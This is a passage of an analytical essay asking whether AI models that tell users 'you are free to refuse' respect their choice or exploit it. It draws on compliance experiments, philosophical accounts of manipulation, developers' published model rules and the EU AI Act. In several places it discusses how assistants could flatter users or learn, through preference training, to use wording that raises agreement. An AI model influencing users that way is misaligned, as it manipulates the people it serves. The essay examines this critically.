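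*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which people discussed a personal problem with a chatbot instructed to treat their actions as justified. Labels warning about this kind of flattery changed how people saw the chatbot but not its effect on them. Reminding users that they are free to decide might likewise make an assistant seem more respectful without changing its influence.

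Repetition is one feature of AI systems that has no real counterpart in the street experiments. A passer-by hears the phrase once, from a stranger, while a regular user of an assistant might read it several times a day and would probably start to skip it. Some of Cox and colleagues' participants found the polite chatbot boring after only two short exchanges.

A very small effect could also matter when repeated across many conversations. Sharma and colleagues use 100 million conversations a day as a cautious figure for a large chatbot. If one conversation in a hundred contained a recommendation followed by the phrase, and the phrase made people one percentage point more likely to accept, 10,000 more people would accept every day. A company with this many users could detect a one-point effect, which is too small for any street experiment to detect.

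The other new feature is that training optimises the wording. Guéguen and Pascual chose the sentence they tested, but developers train assistants partly on people's ratings of replies, so an assistant can pick up phrases people like without anyone deciding it should use them. If users like being told that they are in charge, assistants could say so more often, even after advice that leaves users little to decide. There is no direct evidence that this has happened. Sharma and colleagues tested one model that Anthropic used to predict which replies people prefer, and found that selecting replies with it neither clearly increased nor clearly reduced the share that undermined users' control.

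Varying the source of the request could also help explain how the phrase works. Researchers could send everyone the same written request, with or without the phrase, half from a person and half from a chatbot, and tell recipients which it was. If the phrase works through politeness, reciprocity or guilt, it should increase compliance less when people know that the request comes from a machine. If it works by reducing a threat in the wording of the request, it should increase compliance about as much in both cases. Any extra sentence that merely holds people's attention should also have a similar effect in both cases, so this experiment, too, would need a group that reads a neutral sentence instead of the phrase.

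## Does the wording respect choice or exploit the feeling of choice?

Even if an experiment showed that the phrase makes people more likely to say yes to a chatbot, developers would still have to decide whether to use it. Reminding people that they may refuse looks like ordinary respect, but doing so because it makes them less likely to refuse looks like a trick. A speaker can do both with the same sentence. Whether the wording respects choice therefore depends largely on how it affects the listener and on whether the speaker would still use it if it no longer made people more likely to agree.

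### The case for respect

It is usually true that people are free to refuse. A student asking for bus fare can't make a passer-by hand over money, so telling the passer-by this misleads nobody. The wording can also tell people something they didn't know. In the phone-search experiment, people who learned of their right to refuse were much more likely to be sure they would still be paid if they refused. People who know the consequences of refusing can make a better decision, whether they agree or refuse.

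Defenders of the phrase can also argue that it removes a distortion. If reactance theory is right, some people refuse a plain request only to show that they can. Suppose a woman would happily give a stranger a coin for bus fare but refuses because the stranger's approach annoyed her. Her annoyance has little to do with whether she minds giving the coin. If the added sentence calms her, her answer will be closer to what she thinks about giving away a coin.

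On this view, the wording should be judged by how it increases agreement, not by the increase itself. A surgeon who explains an operation clearly will probably get more consent than one who mumbles, and nobody thinks the clear explanation is wrong for that reason.

A weaker defence of the phrase is that every request has some wording, and any wording influences people. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) discusses the same argument about nudges. A doctor describing an operation has to give its survival rate or its death rate, or at least mention one first, so some defenders of nudges see nothing manipulative in choosing between them deliberately. The entry responds with the example of a man on a crowded subway train. He can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to shove a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. A defender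 of the phrase therefore has to show that this particular influence is a good one.

That is difficult while nobody knows why the phrase works. The argument about distortion depends on the phrase relieving reactance. If it makes people feel guilty about refusing instead, the woman with the coin was judging more clearly before she heard it.

### The case for exploitation

Critics can point out that the marketing blogs that recommend the phrase do so because they expect more people to say yes, and that few would recommend it if it only helped customers decline. The phrase also gives no reason to agree. A passer-by's freedom to keep their coins has no bearing on whether the stranger needs bus fare, so any extra agreement must come from something other than the merits of the request.

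The phrase may also leave refusal as hard as before. Most of the students who were told they had the right to refuse still gave up their phones. Even if the assurance changes little for the listener, the speaker can point to it later if anyone complains. Someone who regrets agreeing will remember being told the choice was theirs, and may blame themselves for a decision they made mainly to avoid an awkward moment.

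The French researchers saw this problem themselves. In 1987, Joule and Beauvois titled their popular book on such techniques *Petit traité de manipulation à l'usage des honnêtes gens*, a short treatise on manipulation for honest people. Their later term "freely consented submission" contains the same tension. The title of Pascual and Guéguen's 2002 paper, which Darnon and Klein give in full, describes the technique as inducing a "sentiment de liberté", a feeling of freedom, and then mentions the paradox of a manipulative freedom. "Feeling" is the right word, since hearing the sentence does not make a passer-by any freer. A provocative title does not prove that the technique is manipulation, but the people who developed it clearly saw it as more than plain courtesy.

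The speaker's motive is the most contested part of the critics' case. If two collectors say the same true sentence in the same tone, one out of respect and the other to raise more money, the passer-by hears no difference. It is hard to see how only the second collector has wronged anyone. But motive affects how a speaker acts on other occasions.

Suppose that, without the phrase, 10 in 100 users of an app would sign up for its newsletter and 90 in 100 would share their contact list, some of them reluctantly. On the invented figures from the phone experiments, adding the phrase would raise newsletter sign-ups to about 22. It would cut contact sharing to about 82, because nine people would take the chance to refuse and only one or two others would be persuaded.

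A company that cared only about acceptances would add the phrase to the newsletter request, which people already refuse quite easily, and leave it out of the request for contacts, where people need the reassurance. The nine users who would have kept their contacts private would never see the phrase. Every sentence the company wrote would be true and no single message would look wrong, so an auditor could find the pattern only by comparing the requests that include the phrase with those that do not.

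### What makes influence manipulative

Whether the phrase is manipulative depends on how manipulation is defined, and philosophers do not agree on a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests the main definitions against tactics that people ordinarily call manipulative, such as guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure. A definition is too narrow if it excludes guilt trips and too broad if it includes dressing up for a job interview.

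One approach defines manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning. Subliminal advertising would be the clearest example if it worked as well as people imagine. The BYAF phrase does not fit this definition, because listeners hear it, understand it and can think about it. But guilt trips and nagging do not completely bypass reasoning either, so falling outside the definition is only weak evidence that the phrase is not manipulative. A looser definition counts any non-rational influence on a decision. The phrase might then qualify as manipulation, since being free to refuse is no reason to agree, but so would a smart suit or a graphic warning about smoking.

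Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defend an influential alternative, that "manipulation is hidden influence", meaning influence that people are not consciously aware of and could not easily become aware of. The BYAF phrase is spoken openly, but its effect is hidden, because few passers-by know that being told they can refuse is supposed to make them more likely to give. If a hidden effect is enough, however, much of ordinary good manners is manipulation too, since few people could explain why a smile helps. The definition also misses some clear cases of manipulation, such as guilt trips, whose targets usually know what is happening.

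Alan Strudler's version is narrower and easier to test. He counts a chain of events as manipulation when it changes someone's behaviour only because the person is unaware of it. Researchers could test whether the phrase depends on such ignorance by having some askers add, "I mention this because people who hear it give more often." If people still gave more than they did after a plain request, the effect would not depend on concealment. If they gave less, the result would be harder to interpret, because the phrase might have stopped working once people understood it, or they might have disliked the asker for sounding calculating.

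A speaker can also hide an intention. Radim Belohrad argues that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones. "The choice is yours" can do this because it may suggest that the speaker has no stake in the answer. People can see that a charity collector with a bucket wants a donation, but they may take an AI shopping assistant for a neutral adviser when the company behind it earns a commission on one of the products. But this definition also has counterexamples. A teenager who nags for a new phone can be manipulative while being open about wanting one.

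In 1996, Robert Noggle described manipulation as a kind of trickery in which the manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if it is focused too heavily on something that matters less to the decision.

On Noggle's account, whether the BYAF phrase is manipulative depends on how it works. Irritation at a polite request for a coin is out of proportion, so using the phrase to relieve it would not be manipulative, because it would bring the listener's emotions closer to what the request warrants. Strong guilt about keeping one's own coin is also out of proportion, so using the phrase to produce that guilt would be manipulative. The phrase would also be manipulative if the speaker knew that refusing would bring a penalty, because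 the listener would falsely believe they were free to refuse.

Supporters of the trickery account disagree about whose standards count. Some ask whether the speaker thinks the resulting belief or emotion is faulty, and others ask whether it is in fact faulty. The difference matters when an assistant passes on a mistake in good faith. If we judge by what the speaker thinks, the assistant has not manipulated the user, although the user is just as misinformed as if the assistant had lied.

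*Interpersonal Manipulation* calls trickery the most influential account of manipulation but argues that it fails where it matters most. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the difficulty that peer pressure and emotional blackmail can work without trickery. In the phone experiment, the students told of their right to refuse mostly had no false belief about it to correct, yet most of them complied.

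Accounts based on pressure fit those students better. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who is not convinced that a drug is the best course, but takes it because the doctor will be upset otherwise. They call this manipulation because the patient could resist, but would find it awkward and difficult. On this account the phrase itself does little wrong, since the pressure comes from the person asking and the setting, and the phrase adds none unless it works through guilt. But it may make a pressured request look like a free one.

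The case for exploitation fits best with Moti Gorin's definition of manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". A speaker who chooses words only to get more acceptances ignores whether the listener has good reason to accept, while one who adds the same words to help people weigh the request calmly takes those reasons into account. This explains how identical sentences can differ morally, and why the app that withholds the phrase from its contact request seems worse than either sentence taken alone. The definition's weakness is that it leaves open which kind of reasons the speaker should track. Giving to charity, for example, may be morally right but unwise for someone short of money.

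Gorin's word "deliberately" is hard to apply when the speaker is a language model. An assistant may pick up the phrase in training without any engineer intending it to raise agreement. The phrase still influences the user, but under definitions that require intent, no one has manipulated them. If the company then measures the effect and its staff keep the phrase because it raises sales, they have formed the intention that was missing at the start.

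### Freedom to decline and freedom to disagree

Most of these arguments concern requests, and they do not fully apply to beliefs. "You are free to decline" means that the listener is allowed to refuse. The speaker can make this true by accepting a refusal, and the listener can test it by refusing. The phrase does not mean that declining would be wise or unwise.

"You are free to disagree" is different because nobody needs permission to disagree. It is literally true of every claim, including that the Earth is round. Listeners generally assume that people have a reason for what they say, so they will look for one here, and the obvious one is that informed people hold different views on the matter. That is a fair suggestion about whether a novel is good or how to weigh privacy against convenience, but it is misleading when someone has misread the dose on a packet.

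Telling readers that they may disagree with a correction could make them less defensive, because Brehm's theory covers the freedom to hold an attitude as well as the freedom to act. But it could also weaken the correction. The Finnish vaccine leaflets do not show how the two effects would balance, because "The decision is entirely up to you" referred to having the vaccine, not to the facts about it.

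Researchers could test whether the sentence misleads people by having them read a correction with or without it, then estimate how many pharmacists out of 100 would agree with the correction. If the average estimate was 95 without the sentence and 85 with it, the sentence would have made a settled fact look more disputed than it is. Asking only whether people accepted the correction could miss this, because the sentence could make them more willing to accept it by easing pressure and less willing by raising doubt about the evidence.

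A better wording separates the fact from the decision: "This tablet contains aspirin. Whether you take it is your decision." This states the fact as confidently as the evidence supports and mentions freedom only where there is something to decide. To leave room for disagreement about the fact, an assistant can ask why the person thinks otherwise and offer to check. This invites a challenge to the claim without suggesting that the person's view is equally well supported.

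When the evidence is mixed, "the decision is yours" is a poor substitute for saying so. If trials of two treatments have given conflicting results, a patient choosing between them needs to know that. Being told only that the choice is theirs could make them think the doctor has no view, or that the difference does not matter.

### What the developers' rules and EU law require

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. In an early version of its document, the Model Spec, OpenAI already aimed to help users make their own best decisions. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* explains that this meant, among other things, not steering users with an agenda.

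OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, announces a revision based on five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Reminding users that they may choose is a small part of that. They also need accurate facts to understand the choice and a practical way to carry out their decision.

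*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email and help them think it over, but it must not treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made. An assistant that says "it's up to you" because it expects the phrase to make the user give in more easily comes close to breaking this rule. It has already settled on an answer and is using the talk of choice to get the user to accept it.

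Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. A useful difficult case would be a sentence that truthfully tells users they are free to choose but also makes them more likely to agree. OpenAI could show the same reply in two settings, one where the model adds the sentence to inform the user and one where a business has asked for it to increase sales. It could then explain whether the model should treat them differently.

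The 2025 version gave detailed examples of political persuasion, and its rule depended on the target. OpenAI (2025) barred content designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or groups, such as a letter playing on a neighbour's insecurities, but allowed a persuasive speech for a general audience. Adding the BYAF phrase to a general appeal would not have broken that rule, because the phrase is the same for everyone and does not exploit any particular person's fears.

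Businesses that build on OpenAI's models also affect how far the current document protects users. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change, and Newsroom America describes the new guidance on human agency as defaults too. A company running a sales chatbot might therefore be able to relax that guidance. OpenAI also has firmer commitments, including one against using its models to manipulate people or undermine their autonomy, and Mowshowitz found those unchanged. But OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document, so the rules are evidence of what the company wants but only weak evidence of how its models behave.

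In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic says it wants Claude to influence people through evidence and sound argument, and to appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. It also wants Claude to avoid creating false impressions with technically true statements. If Claude added "You are free to disagree" to a well-established medical fact, it could give the false impression that the fact is in dispute.

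Anthropic also treats it as a warning sign if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing. This test resembles the hidden-influence account, and it separates two uses of the BYAF phrase quite well. An assistant could easily explain, "I said that so you'd know there is no penalty for refusing." Most sellers would be embarrassed to explain, "I said that because people agree more often when they hear it." But a model's account of its own reasons may be wrong. If training made the phrase a habit because users liked hearing it, the model might still sincerely give the first explanation.

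Anthropic accepts that judgement is less predictable and harder to evaluate than a fixed rule. This phrase is hard to evaluate because an outsider who reads one reply can't tell whether the assistant used it out of respect or as a sales tactic. A fixed rule, such as always using the phrase before asking for personal data, would be clumsier, but anyone could check whether the assistant followed it.

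European Union law sets a much higher threshold for prohibited manipulation than either company's document. Article 5 of the AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The ban has applied since February 2025, and companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

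The BYAF phrase would rarely meet these conditions. It might lead someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, such as giving two euros to a charity, but the phrase is true, and losing two euros is not significant harm. A chatbot that used it to sell ruinous loans to people in debt would come much closer to meeting them. Even then, a regulator would probably have a stronger case against what the chatbot said about the loans than against its reminder that the customer could refuse.

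The European Commission's guidelines on the ban, also from February 2025, distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims, gives accurate and relevant information and supports people's ability to choose freely. Telling users that they are free to choose meets at most part of the last requirement. Under the guidelines, a system that learned manipulative techniques in training can fall under the ban even if its provider did not intend this. The ban can therefore cover cases that definitions requiring intent would miss, although the harm still has to be significant.

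### Correcting a mistake about a medicine

The differences between wordings are easiest to judge in a single case. Suppose a user with a bad cold has taken eight 500-milligram tablets of paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) since the morning, and eight is the usual daily maximum for an adult. The user tells an assistant that a cold-and-flu drink at bedtime will be safe because it is a different medicine. This belief is false and dangerous because many of these drinks also contain paracetamol. Developers have considered such cases. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mention an August update to the Model Spec that clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises.

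The versions of the reply differ only in their endings. Each begins with these facts: "Many cold-and-flu drinks contain paracetamol. You have already had a full day's dose, so any more could damage your liver."

| Wording | Ending of the reply |
|---|---|
| Controlling | "You must check the ingredients before you drink it." |
| Neutral | "Please check the ingredients before you drink it." |
| BYAF phrase | "Please check the ingredients before you drink it. But you are free to accept or refuse." |
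| Usable way to decline | "Please check the ingredients before you drink it. If you'd rather not, reply 'skip' and I'll suggest a hot drink with no medicine in it." |

None of the endings is plainly false. "You must" would be false as a claim to authority, because an assistant can't forbid anyone to drink anything. Most readers will take it as a statement about safety, like an instruction on a medicine packet, and in that sense it is reasonable. The BYAF phrase is true. The offer in the last version is true only if typing "skip" does what the assistant promises.

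A user can ignore any of these replies, so how easy it is to refuse depends mostly on what the assistant does afterwards. If the user declines to look at the box and the assistant asks again in its next three messages, the BYAF phrase was an empty assurance. To honour the refusal, the assistant has to drop the request, but it need not take back the warning. If the user then asks whether the drink is all right after all, the honest answer is the same as before.

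The "skip" version has a practical advantage because it gives someone who has thrown the box away, or who can't read the small print, a safe alternative. The neutral version leaves that person with a request they can't carry out, and the BYAF version adds only that they don't have to try. The ready-made "skip" reply does less to relieve embarrassment than "I'd rather not" did in the phone experiments, because few people are embarrassed to refuse a chatbot.

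The reasons matter more than the last sentence in all four replies. Each reply mentions the paracetamol and the liver, so a user can check the box because of the danger, whatever they think of the ending. Without those facts, "Please check the ingredients, but you are free to refuse" gives the user nothing to go on except the assistant's pleasant manner, which is a bad reason to take or skip a medicine. If the assistant had the facts wrong, as the models in the persuasion trials often did, changing the last sentence would not fix the reply.

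It is harder to say whether the developer would keep each wording if it lowered agreement. The question hardly matters for the controlling and neutral versions, since neither promises any freedom. A developer who found that "you must" made more people ignore the warning would be right to drop it. The reply is meant to protect someone's liver, and preferring words that people will act on isn't manipulative.

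If fewer users agree after the BYAF phrase, the reason matters. Suppose 80 in 100 users check the box after the neutral reply and 70 do after the BYAF reply. The missing ten may have understood the danger and decided to skip the drink without checking. They would be safe, and the lower figure would be no reason to remove the phrase. Or they may have taken "you are free to refuse" as a sign that the risk was small. The phrase would then have misled them about the medicine, and the developer should remove it even though it is true.

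The developer could tell these apart by asking users how dangerous they think the drink is and whether they had it. The same questions are worth asking if agreement rises. If 90 users check the box but understand the risk no better than before, the phrase has only made them more compliant. That does no harm while the advice is good, but the same users would probably comply just as readily when the assistant was wrong.
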